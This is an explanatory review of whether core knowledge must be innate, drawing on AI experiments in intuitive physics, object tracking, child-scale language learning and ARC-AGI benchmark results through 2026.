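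Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA, a model trained on natural videos, on pairs of videos showing one possible and one impossible event. Its prediction error was higher for the impossible event in 98% of pairs on the IntPhys test, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. Guessing would give 50%. A version trained on only 128 hours of online tutorials still scored above 70% on every physical principle tested. The researchers concluded that understanding intuitive physics doesn't require hardwired core knowledge.

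A child is awake for 128 hours in less than two weeks. But training took about 2,000 passes through the same recordings, the equivalent of 30 years of video. V-JEPA was also close to chance on solidity and collisions, whereas infants seem to expect solidity by two and a half months. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such interactions are too rare in the training videos.

### Harder tests

A teleporting object breaks the laws of physics, but it also makes an unusual pattern of motion on the screen, and V-JEPA might be responding only to the pattern. Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026) tested this in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models* by transforming videos from GRASP and IntPhys. A mirrored video of a falling ball is still physically possible, but an upside-down one shows the ball falling upwards. On GRASP, V-JEPA's surprise score correctly rose for upside-down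 and time-reversed videos but not for mirrored ones. On IntPhys, where V-JEPA had scored 98%, its surprise score rose for the mirrored videos instead.

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with realistic scenes and moving cameras. The same outcome is possible in one version of a scene and impossible in another. For example, a ball can roll straight on if its path is clear, but not if bricks block it. V-JEPA's score fell to 54%, its successor V-JEPA 2 reached 58%, and adults got 96%. No infants took the test, so the results don't show that these networks know less than a baby.

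V-JEPA 2 may also contain more information than its surprise shows. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports a score of 78% on IntPhys 2 for a small extra network trained to judge videos from V-JEPA 2's internal descriptions. The score dropped by 61 points when the extra network was given only a single frame, so it was using events over time. But the extra network had to learn from labelled examples, which infants don't get. The scores are also all multiples of 1/51, which suggests that the test set had only about 51 items.

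Su and colleagues trained V-JEPA on SAYCam, and it scored 50% on IntPhys 2, no better than guessing. V-JEPA 2, trained on more than 1.7 million hours of video, scored 52% in the same comparison. When every network is near chance, the scores can't show whether a child's video is better or worse to learn from than other video.

Su and colleagues suspect that video alone isn't enough, because children also move around and act on things. Dupoux and colleagues argue that a learner that only watches has trouble telling causes from correlations.

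### Objects out of sight

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, tested V-JEPA 2 for object permanence more directly. They hid the strip of the picture that a ball was moving through and had the network predict what was there. They checked whether the prediction was closer to a scene with the ball or to the same scene without it. When the ball had just disappeared, one version's prediction was closer to the scene with the ball 92% of the time. About a quarter of a second later, the figure was 0%. A faint trace of the ball remained, but too little to change the result. By comparison, chicks can keep track of a hidden object for about a minute.

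The result depends on how the test is set up. When the researchers also hid 90% of the surrounding picture, as in the original training, the same version kept track of the ball for 1.1 seconds. More training can also correct the failure. In one experiment, 3,000 extra training steps on artificial scenes with containers raised the share of correct predictions about a hidden object from 5% to 100%. Further training on natural video extended the network's memory for moving objects to between 1.1 and 1.6 seconds.

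The container training raised the network's score on the older IntPhys test from 84% to 93%, but so did similar training without containers. A high score on IntPhys is therefore poor evidence that a network has object permanence.

### How the Zero-shot World Model works

Aw and colleagues had more success with children's video. Their network, the Zero-shot World Model, performs several visual tasks "zero-shot", meaning without being trained on them or shown examples.

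It trains on a single task. The researchers take two frames of video, 0.15 to 0.45 seconds apart, and divide each into 1,024 square patches. The network sees all of the first frame and a random 10% of the second, about 102 patches, and fills in the rest:

predicted second frame = Ψ(first frame, 10% of second frame)

Ψ is the network, and training reduces the average squared difference between the predicted pixels and the real ones. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the patches from the second mainly add information about how things, or the camera, have moved. In a test on other videos, revealing just ten patches removed 65% of the prediction error.

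After training, the researchers find out what the network has learned by making a small change to its input and comparing the predictions.

- *Motion.* They add a white dot to the first frame and predict the second frame with and without it. If the dot is in column 100 and the two predictions differ most in column 112, that point has moved 12 pixels to the right.
- *Depth.* They use pictures from two side-by-side cameras, like a pair of eyes, in place of the two frames. The motion readout shows how far each point shifts between them, and nearer points shift further.
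- *Object boundaries.* They move one patch of a cup, say, to a new place in the second frame, and keep the corners of the picture fixed to signal that the camera is still. The network predicts that the rest of the cup will move too. The motion readout then shows which pixels have moved, and those pixels count as the object.
- *Physics.* They reveal where a hand will be in the second frame, and the network predicts what will happen to the objects on the table.

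### What it learned from children

Aw and colleagues trained a smaller and a larger version on BabyView, and other versions on about 7,000 hours of more varied video. Where the smaller and larger versions score differently, the table gives both scores.

| Task | Children's video | Varied video | Specialist networks trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion: accuracy in locating points | 62% and 65% | 71% and 74% | 58–63% for three leading systems |
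| Depth: choosing the farther of two points | 94% and 89% | 98% and 96% | 100% for a system that also uses two cameras |
| Object boundaries: overlap with the correct outline (1 is perfect) | 0.50 | 0.52 and 0.61 | 0.51 and 0.62 for the two best |
| Physics: effects of a moving hand | 94% and 95% | 98% and 100% | None available |

The network also did about as well on most tasks after training on 132 hours from one child, or about two weeks of waking life. Going through that child's recordings only once, roughly in order of age, made little difference. A single pass in that order is much closer to a child's situation than V-JEPA's 2,000 passes.

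The type of training mattered a lot. V-JEPA 2 scored above 90% on the physics test after its usual training, but only 37% after training on the same 868 hours of children's video. Aw and colleagues also tried hiding 45% of each frame instead of 90% of the second. This hides the same amount in total, but the first frame no longer shows the whole scene.

| Patches hidden during training | Motion | Depth | Object boundaries |
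|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the second frame only | 62% | 94% | 0.50 |
| 90% of both frames | 54% | 72% | 0.48 |
| 45% of both frames | 48% | 74% | 0.21 |

Performance on depth dropped sharply either way, but performance on object boundaries dropped sharply only in the 45% version. The readouts also mattered. When the researchers compared the network's internal descriptions of different patches instead of using the readouts, the standard version's scores fell to 53%, 87% and 0.42. So neither the training task nor the readouts alone can explain the results.

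### What the designers built in

Aw and colleagues describe their model as a form of "architectural nativism". The network learns its content from video, while the architecture, the training task and the readouts are built in. They suggest that evolution could have supplied similar readouts as circuits compact enough for the genome to encode. In their view, the results challenge nativists who think a lot of content is innate.

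The readouts are the hardest part to classify. The one for object boundaries relies on the rule that whatever moves together is one object, which is close to Spelke's principle of cohesion. The network learned from video which pixels tend to move together, but people chose to look for this and to count those pixels as an object. A nativist could therefore say that the readout contains the concept of an object. Aw and colleagues regard a readout as an instruction for doing a task that includes no examples of it.

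Either way, the model is a partial answer to Carey's challenge to explain how a child could build the concept *object* from sensory ones. It shows that prediction and a check on what moves together can provide much of the concept. A full answer would need a learner that comes up with the check by itself, which Aw and colleagues leave for future work.

The physics test is fairly undemanding. It has only 100 pairs of frames, and a prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real second frame than to the first. The test covers basic effects of contact and support, such as whether one object pushes another, but the network doesn't have to tell possible events from impossible ones.

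The test doesn't cover object permanence either. Aw and colleagues left it out because a network might fail only because it lacks memory. That is reasonable for a test of physics, but object permanence is the expectation at the centre of the debate over infants and chicks. The present network takes in only two frames, less than half a second apart, so it can't keep track of something that stays hidden for longer.

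The recordings also start too late to show how the youngest infants learn. BabyView begins at about five months, when infants already pass several tests of what they expect from objects. The amount of video isn't the obstacle, since the network made 80% of its eventual progress on depth after the equivalent of about four days of waking experience, and on physics after about eight. Object boundaries took longer, at more than two months.

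The content of the video is a bigger problem. Younger infants see less sharply and handle fewer things, and *EgoBabyVLM* cites evidence that infants' views shift from faces to hands as they grow. Older infants aim the camera by turning their heads, and they may already be using what they know about objects to decide where to look. If so, the network's training data depends partly on what the infants already knew. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* draws on recordings from 100 infants that begin at three weeks of age, so researchers could try training a network on video from younger infants.

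### Networks raised like chicks

Experimenters can match a network's experience to an animal's much more closely with chicks than with children. In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2024), Pandey, Lee and colleagues raised newborn chicks in chambers that each contained a single object. They then rebuilt the chambers in a video-game engine, recorded what an agent would see as it moved around, and trained networks on those images.

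*Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) contrasts chicks, which learn from very little experience, with machine-learning systems, which typically need thousands to millions of labelled images. In an earlier experiment, chicks that had seen one object from a limited range of angles recognised it from all 11 new angles, even though changing the angle can alter the image more than changing the object.

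When Pandey and colleagues gave networks the same visual experience as the chicks, the networks also learned to recognise objects from new angles. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) reports similar success with transformers, which lack the built-in assumptions of convolution. These networks treated views that came close together in time as related. Much of the apparent gap between chicks and machines therefore came from comparing chicks that saw a continuous scene with networks trained on unconnected photographs.

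This weakens any argument that chicks see too few objects to learn an object's shape and so must have innate knowledge of it. But it does little to weaken Spelke's position, since she doesn't think infants rely much on shape to keep track of objects. A matched test of object permanence would be more informative. Researchers could train a network on four days of a smoothly moving object that is never hidden, then test whether it predicts that the object is still there behind a screen.

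### Number in untrained networks

An untrained network has learned nothing, so any ability it has must come from its architecture. In 2021 Gwangsu Kim and colleagues reported that an image-recognition network with random connections contained units that responded most strongly to particular numbers of dots. If they are right, a rough sense of number could be innate by Spelke's definition even though neither people nor evolution had stored anything about number in the network.

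In 2020, Xi Zhang and Xiaolin Wu had already criticised an earlier report of such units in a trained network. A network has so many units that some will appear, by chance, to respond most strongly to a particular number, especially if researchers test them on few pictures. If each of 40,000 units has a 1% chance of passing the test by luck, about 400 will pass. Zhang and Wu argued that researchers could use the same method to find number units in any random network.

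Kim's group also used the units' responses to judge which of two pictures had more dots, which is better evidence than the units' preferences alone. But the group had to train a separate classifier to do this, so the complete system had learned something. Pictures with more dots also tend to have more edges and cover a larger area, and researchers can hold only some of these features constant at once.

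Even if the units are real, they can't explain how the newborns in Izard's experiment matched shapes to syllables, because the network receives only pictures.

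## Whether language can be learned without an inborn grammar

Networks can learn something about objects from as much video as a child sees, but the best-known argument for innate knowledge is about grammar. In 1965 Noam Chomsky argued that the speech children hear fits infinitely many grammars, yet children reliably settle on the same complex rules. He concluded that they are born with a universal grammar, which limits the grammars they can consider. Language models have no such limits, so researchers can test part of the argument by training them on about as many words as a child hears.

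### The poverty of the stimulus

Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models*, set it out in steps that amount to this:

1. To learn a language, a child must find the right rules among many possible ones.
2. The speech the child hears is limited and noisy, and it leaves most of the wrong rules standing.
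3. Children reliably find the right rules anyway.
4. It isn't obvious how a general way of learning could do this from the same speech.
5. So children must have biases that are specific to language.

The standard example is how English turns statements into questions. "The dog will bark" becomes "Will the dog bark?" A child could explain this with a word-order rule, which moves the first helper verb (such as "will" or "can") to the front, or with a structural rule, which moves the helper verb of the main clause. For "The dog that can swim will bark", the structural rule gives "Will the dog that can swim bark?", while the word-order rule gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?"

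Children consistently follow the structural rule by about age four and a half. Sentences that would show them which rule is right make up less than 0.1% of the speech addressed to them, by one estimate that Yang and colleagues cite, and 0.22% by their own count. If sentences average five words, a child who has heard 10 million words has heard 2 million sentences. At a rate of 0.1%, 2,000 of those would still show which rule is right.

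The argument's first three steps show only that children need some bias, as every learner does. The claim that the bias is specific to language depends on the fourth step, that nobody has a good alternative explanation. A general learner that learned language from a child's experience would provide one.

### The gap in words

By age five, a child has heard between 6 million and 60 million words, according to the studies Yang and colleagues review. Large language models train on tens of trillions, about a million times as many. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich attribute this gap to the prior knowledge a child brings to language. That can't be the whole explanation, because a large model also learns facts, programming and dozens of languages from its text, and learning grammar may take only a small part of that text. Children also see what people are talking about, but blind children learn to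 speak too, so sight can't be essential.

BabyLM, a yearly contest that began in 2023, tests how much a network can learn from limited text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets a limit of 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another. The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ only slightly, one grammatical and one not. A network gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Guessing would score 50%, and individual people score about 90%.

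| Network | Words of training text | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner | 100 million | 86% |
| Ten leading entries, September 2026 | 10 million | 67–73% |
| Best entry by May 2026 | 100 million | 81% |

The 2024 scores come from a review, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon's *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026). The later scores come from the public rankings, as reported in two papers by contest entrants, Yang, Zhu and colleagues' *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) and *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026).

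GPT-BERT's higher scores don't mean that the field has gone backwards, because entrants in 2024 could repeat their text as often as they liked. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, explain that the organisers then limited networks to the equivalent of ten passes through their text, partly because no child hears the same sentences dozens or hundreds of times. GPT-BERT's text also wasn't much like what a child hears, since only about 10% of it was speech to children and two thirds came from educational web pages and material written by a larger language model.

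Even so, networks can learn a good deal of grammar from this much text. Charpentier and colleagues report that some entries did about as well on BLiMP as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on trillions of words. The entries were weaker at other things. On a test of everyday physical knowledge, the ten leading entries of September 2026 scored between 36% and 41%, when guessing would give 37.5%.

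### The sentences children rarely hear

BLiMP mostly tests grammar that is common in ordinary text, whereas Chomsky's argument concerns sentences that children rarely or never hear. Yang and colleagues built a test, PoSH-Bench, from four such cases. One is question formation, and another is the rule that allows "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" but not "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?"

GPT-2, an early language model, scored 65% on this test after training on 10 million words. It scored barely above chance on question formation, and training it on 50 million words did not help. Bazin and colleagues point out that networks in an earlier study, trained only on transcripts of conversations with children, also failed to follow the structural rule.

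Yang and colleagues stress that networks with no inborn syntax did better than chance overall after training on only 10 million words, while Bazin and colleagues point out that no network trained on about as many words as a child hears has refuted Chomsky's argument. Both are right, because the networks learned some of what nativists thought they couldn't, but not the nativists' standard example, and children generally need fewer words than networks do.

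Yang and colleagues added three biases to the networks, two of them specific to language. These improved the networks' grammar in general but did not consistently help with the four cases. A nativist might expect a network to catch up once it has the right grammatical bias, and linguists have proposed many other constraints, so this is weak evidence against universal grammar. It does show that not every linguistic bias is enough.

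More general biases can help with grammar too. In *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026) used one part of their network to compare words with one another and a separate part to pass along information about the words themselves. When trained on 10 million words, this design scored higher than a standard one on BLiMP. Some of the largest gains were in matching verbs to their subjects and in restrictions like the one on "Who did he trust?" This architectural bias contains no rules of English or any other language.

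It is less clear whether these networks learn as children do. GPT-2 got the same BLiMP score when trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children as when trained on 4.3 million words of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues see this as a sign that networks and children learn differently. But researchers disagree about how much speech addressed to children matters even for children's own learning, and children in some communities hear very little of it.

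### Installing a prior for language

Researchers can train a bias into a network beforehand instead of building it into the network's design. McCoy and Griffiths did this with formal languages in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025). A formal language is a set of strings that follow a rule, such as "one or more copies of AB", which allows AB, ABAB and so on. They defined a Bayesian prior that gave higher probability to languages with simpler rules, and drew languages from it at random.

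They then used meta-learning to give a network the same bias. For each language, they trained a copy of the network on some of the strings and tested it on others. They used the copy's errors to adjust the original network's starting connections, so that the next copy would learn that language better. They repeated this with thousands of languages.

The network then learned 56 new formal languages from nearly as few examples as a Bayesian program with a similar prior, and about a tenth as many as an ordinary network needed. The Bayesian program took between a minute and seven days per language, while the network took at most two and a half minutes.

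The network was also fast enough to learn from 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to their children, which would have been impractical for the Bayesian program. On this text, the installed bias made much less difference. McCoy and Griffiths measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a network chooses between at each point. The network with the bias reached 19.67, and an ordinary one reached 19.75. The largest improvement, from 57.4 to 51.2, came when a small network was trained on only 1/32 of the text.

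On tests of English grammar, the bias helped mainly with repeated structures, as in "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen". That makes sense because repetition was one of the building blocks of the formal languages. Without those items, the scores on one set of sentence pairs were 73.3% and 73.2%. *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, a comment on the work, argues that the simulations do not show rapid learning of English. The small gains on the full text support that criticism.

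Critics also question whether the network acquired a prior at all. In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) argue that it got only a good starting point. McCoy and Griffiths had trained it on each new language for at most 15 passes. When Well and colleagues trained it for longer, its predictions for new strings got worse, which a Bayesian learner's prior would normally prevent.

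They also tested the network on strings with a number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 examples with at most 16 As each, the network correctly predicted where strings ended if they had up to 38 As, and failed on every longer one. The Bayesian program had learned the rule, which works at any length. McCoy and Griffiths had missed the difference because their score included only the 25 most common strings.

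Goodale et al. (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, found that practising on a single well-chosen formal language could help as much as practising on 5,000. They think the network acquires useful mechanisms, such as a way of counting, rather than a set of probabilities for different languages. Such a mechanism is still an inductive bias, and the network did generalise well beyond 16 As. But the experiment doesn't show that training can faithfully transfer a chosen Bayesian prior.

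Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich used no linguistic rules. Their network learned to predict Wikipedia text after training only on randomly generated sequences. They designed the systems that generated these sequences so that the output would statistically resemble text, with a few very common symbols, many rare ones and weak links between distant symbols. To produce the distant links, they let some parts of each system change at every step and others only every second, fourth or eighth step, and so on.

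The network read a million bytes of English, or about 200,000 words. A child who hears 10 million words by age five hears 200,000 in about five weeks. The network also compressed computer code, DNA and piano music better than the standard compression programs it was compared with, so its prior was not specific to language.

This is the better evidence that a general prior can help a lot in learning language, but it concerns prediction, not grammar. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich didn't test whether the network prefers grammatical sentences, and it could predict spelling and common phrases well without having learned how questions are formed. Its predictions were still worse than those of large language models. The researchers had also tuned its prior on real text.

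### Impossible languages

Networks may also be too flexible to be good models of children. Chomsky has argued that networks learn "impossible" languages as easily as real ones. These languages have rules that no human language uses, such as forming questions by reversing the whole sentence. In 2020, Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers reported evidence that supported him. Their networks easily learned to match verbs to subjects even in partly reversed sentences.

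Julie Kallini and colleagues challenged this in 2024. They trained GPT-2 on English and on unnaturally altered versions of the same text, and it learned English more efficiently. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages* (2025) argues that such experiments could reveal which biases support human language learning.

*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) replies that GPT-2 learned several of the altered languages almost as easily as English, and that the hardest one consisted of randomly shuffled words. Random shuffling is a poor test because no learner could predict a random order, whatever its biases. Ten different words can appear in about 3.6 million orders, so shuffling can add up to 22 bits of randomness to a ten-word sentence.

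Reversing a text is a fairer test, because it adds no randomness and a perfect predictor would do equally well in either direction. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), GPT-2's final prediction error was 0.83 on natural text and 1.81 on reversed text. But training lasted fewer than 200 steps, so the gap may show only that the network learned reversed text more slowly at first. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) tested many new alterations and found that GPT-2 did not reliably separate possible languages from impossible ones. For now, the preference for natural languages seems to depend heavily on which unnatural ones researchers test.

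If networks turn out to prefer natural languages, universal grammar will no longer be the only explanation for what human languages have in common, because any learner that predicts words in order might favour the same patterns. If networks have no such preference, they lack a bias that people seem to have and would be poor models of children. The human bias might still come from limits on memory or attention instead of an inborn grammar.

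Whether children could learn an impossible language is also uncertain. Nobody can ethically raise a child on one, and adults who learn small artificial languages in a laboratory already speak a natural language. The claim that children couldn't therefore rests mostly on the fact that no known community speaks such a language.

### Two routes to the same grammar

Large language models learn a lot of grammar without starting with one, so an inborn grammar isn't logically required. Nativists can accept this, because their argument is about learners with a child's experience. If a network learned grammar as well as children do from as many words as a child hears, it would refute the argument's fourth step and remove the reason for believing the fifth, that children have an inborn grammar. They could still have one, since evolution may have given them a grammar they could have learned anyway.

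To find out whether children learn grammar the way neural networks do, researchers would have to compare which rules each learns first and what mistakes each makes, among other things. Yang and colleagues began by comparing networks' scores with those of children at ages when they would have heard about as many words as the networks were trained on. The tests were too different for an exact comparison, but children learned most of what was tested from fewer words, which suggests that they don't learn grammar the way these networks do.

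## How AI performs on tests built from core knowledge

A score shows how well a learner does, but not how much knowledge or practice it needed to get there. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that this makes skill a poor measure of intelligence. Designers can buy almost any level of skill at a single task with enough built-in knowledge or enough practice, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the weights he gives to different tasks and ways of teaching them, his formula amounts to:

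intelligence = average over many tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Generalisation difficulty is how far a good solution has to go beyond what would have worked on the training examples. Priors are the amount of information about the solution that a learner has at the start, and experience is the amount it picks up along the way. If two learners start with the same priors and reach the same skill, the one that needed less experience is more intelligent.

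Nobody can calculate these amounts exactly, because they depend on the length of the shortest program that solves the task, and no general method can find that program. Chollet worked around this by creating a set of puzzles that require only priors everyone has and provide so few examples that nobody gets much experience.

### A puzzle that needs objects

The test is now called ARC-AGI-1, after its original name, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet based the permitted priors on Spelke's work. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, lists them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its report on the latest version of the test:

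- objects, which hold together, persist, collide and hide one another
- basic geometry and topology, such as symmetry, rotation and the difference between inside and outside
- basic physics, such as gravity, momentum and bouncing
- agents, which pursue goals

Chollet's 2019 list also included counting and comparing small numbers. The designers leave out words, digits, pictures of real things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". Their list is looser than Spelke's because it includes gravity and bouncing, which aren't among her principles for objects.

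Here is an invented puzzle, much smaller than most real ones, in which # is a filled square:

```
Example 1            Example 2            New grid
##..     ##..        .#..     ....        #..#
#..#  →  #...        ...#  →  ...#        ..##  →  ?
....     ....        ..##     ..##        ....
```

Someone who sees objects in these grids will probably conclude that the rule is "keep the biggest object", and will remove the top-left square of the new grid. That grid has 12 squares, so there are 2¹² = 4,096 possible answers, and for a learner with no bias the two examples support all of them equally, just as the rules in the three-input example split 32 to 32.

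A learner can also solve this puzzle without any notion of an object. The rule "keep a filled square if another filled square shares a side with it" fits both examples and gives the same answer. A convolutional network could learn that rule. The two rules give different answers only on other grids, such as one with a group of two squares and a group of four. A correct answer therefore suggests that the solver has a useful bias, but perhaps not the one the designers intended.

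### How programs caught up on the grid puzzles

The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best entry reached 53.5% with a network that trained further on the examples in each puzzle. Language models did badly until late 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering.

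ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that take more steps. People need about five minutes for each, compared with 30 seconds for the originals. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that people with no training can solve all the new puzzles, and that the best of that year's 1,455 teams scored 24%.

The foundation released the results of the next contest on 4 December 2026. Four teams passed 85% on the private puzzles, and Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. Chen's score won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

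A model may have trained on many puzzles similar to one it has never seen. A laboratory can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked, and repeat this millions of times. The ARC Prize Foundation believes the leading models have trained heavily on such material, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning called 3 green and 6 magenta. Those are ARC's colour codes, and the prompt mentioned neither the codes nor ARC. The model had clearly seen ARC material in training, but we can't tell from this how much of its score depended on it.

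### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, and nothing changes until the player acts. The first level is easy and introduces the basic idea, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers required that random play almost never win a level after the first. The 25 public games are for demonstration, and the private ones used for official scores are deliberately different and harder.

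The score compares the number of actions a program takes with the number people took:

level score = (human actions / program's actions)²

A cap limits the credit a program gets for using fewer actions than people did. A program that takes 20 actions where people took 10 scores 25% on that level, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, a program that matches people on the first four levels and fails the last gets (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/15, or 67%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the time a program spends computing doesn't affect its score.

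To measure human performance, the foundation paid members of the public to come to a test centre in San Francisco, where ten people tried each game once. The baseline for a level is roughly the median among those who completed it. The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten finished each one. This does not imply that a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48%.

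Programs scored near zero at first and overtook people within six months. The table gives scores on the private games. A harness is the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and procedure. The standard harness here lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
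| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The spring figure comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures come from Faisal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

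Smaller systems improved too. In the contest, where programs run offline on limited hardware, Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard using an open language model on a single graphics card. Its agents try a few actions at a time and keep files of the rules they have confirmed, the guesses they have ruled out and any scripts worth reusing. The network's connections don't change in response to the test games, so an agent stores what it learns about a game only in those files and in the text it is currently working with.

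### What a harness supplies

The gap between the two columns may arise partly because some harnesses give a model knowledge that the test is supposed to measure.

OpenAI looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's low score and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but the foundation's own tests of GPT-6 Astra later showed an even larger gap.

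This kind of harness gives a model memory but no facts about games, and people also remember their plans from one key press to the next. The 99.9% is therefore the fairer figure to compare with human scores, even if the standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models. Memory also seems to have been most of what GPT-6 Astra lacked. With the standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With its reasoning preserved, it scored at least 98.4% at every setting from medium up.

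Other harnesses give the model a method to follow. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe one called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. It has the model decide what the objects in a game are, write the rules as a program, test that program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games. That score is somewhat inflated, because the researchers reran games with scores below 80 at a higher effort setting and kept the better result. The procedure closely resembles EMPA's, but the model writes the rules in ordinary code and isn't limited to a vocabulary that the designers chose.

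People who build a harness around games they have seen can also include knowledge that helps only with those games. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another game. The foundation therefore keeps such results off its official leaderboard.

GPT-6 Astra's result is harder to attribute to human help of this kind, because the harness that raised its score to 99.9% only managed its memory. ARC Prize observed the model turning unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to keep track of them. GPT-6 Astra seems to have acquired in training a way of working that EMPA's designers had to build into their program.

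### Systems with little experience

A few researchers have tried to solve the grid puzzles with as little training as possible. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that started with random weights and trained for an hour and a half on one graphics card. It learned from about 1,000 puzzles, including the examples (but not the answers) from the puzzles it would be tested on. It scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

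This network has no built-in concept of objects, but its design encodes each square's position in the grid. It also learns a separate label for each puzzle, which lets it share what it learns across puzzles with different rules. A general learner picked up useful concepts from very little data, which appears to support empiricism. But Vakde points out that every concept in the test puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. People had designed those puzzles around core knowledge, so the network's training data was far better organised than anything an infant sees.

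Another system, CompressARC, trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve, so any bias it has must come from its architecture and learning method. It scores between 20% and 34% on ARC-AGI-1 and about 4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize. Small networks have improved since then. Faisal mentions one with 76 million parameters that was trained from scratch and scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. The language model in Frieder's entry, which scored 87.22% there, is more than 2,000 times as large.

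AlexNot uses hand-written priors and no neural network. According to Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, it searches for the program that best compresses a puzzle's examples. It improves candidate programs through a process modelled on evolution, and pattern-matchers based on core knowledge guide the search. In Bayesian terms, the preference for short programs is a prior over rules, and the pattern-matchers address the search problem that Spelke calls the curse of a compositional mind.

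AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds per puzzle on an ordinary processor. That is well below the best systems of 2026 but nearly twice the score of Vakde's network. When Case and Danger combined AlexNot with the network that had won the 2025 contest with 24%, the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. Those two scores may come from different puzzles, so the exact gain is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that a system with hand-written priors can solve some puzzles that a trained network misses.

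### The experience that the score leaves out

By Chollet's definition, a network that scores 7% after training on 1,000 puzzles might be more intelligent than one that scores 90% after training on much of the internet. The official scores can't show this, because ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a program takes in a new game and ignores everything the program learned beforehand. Large language models train on vastly more words than a child hears. The result of that training could be called a prior, since the model has it before the game starts, or it could be called experience, but both belong in the denominator of Chollet's formula for intelligence.

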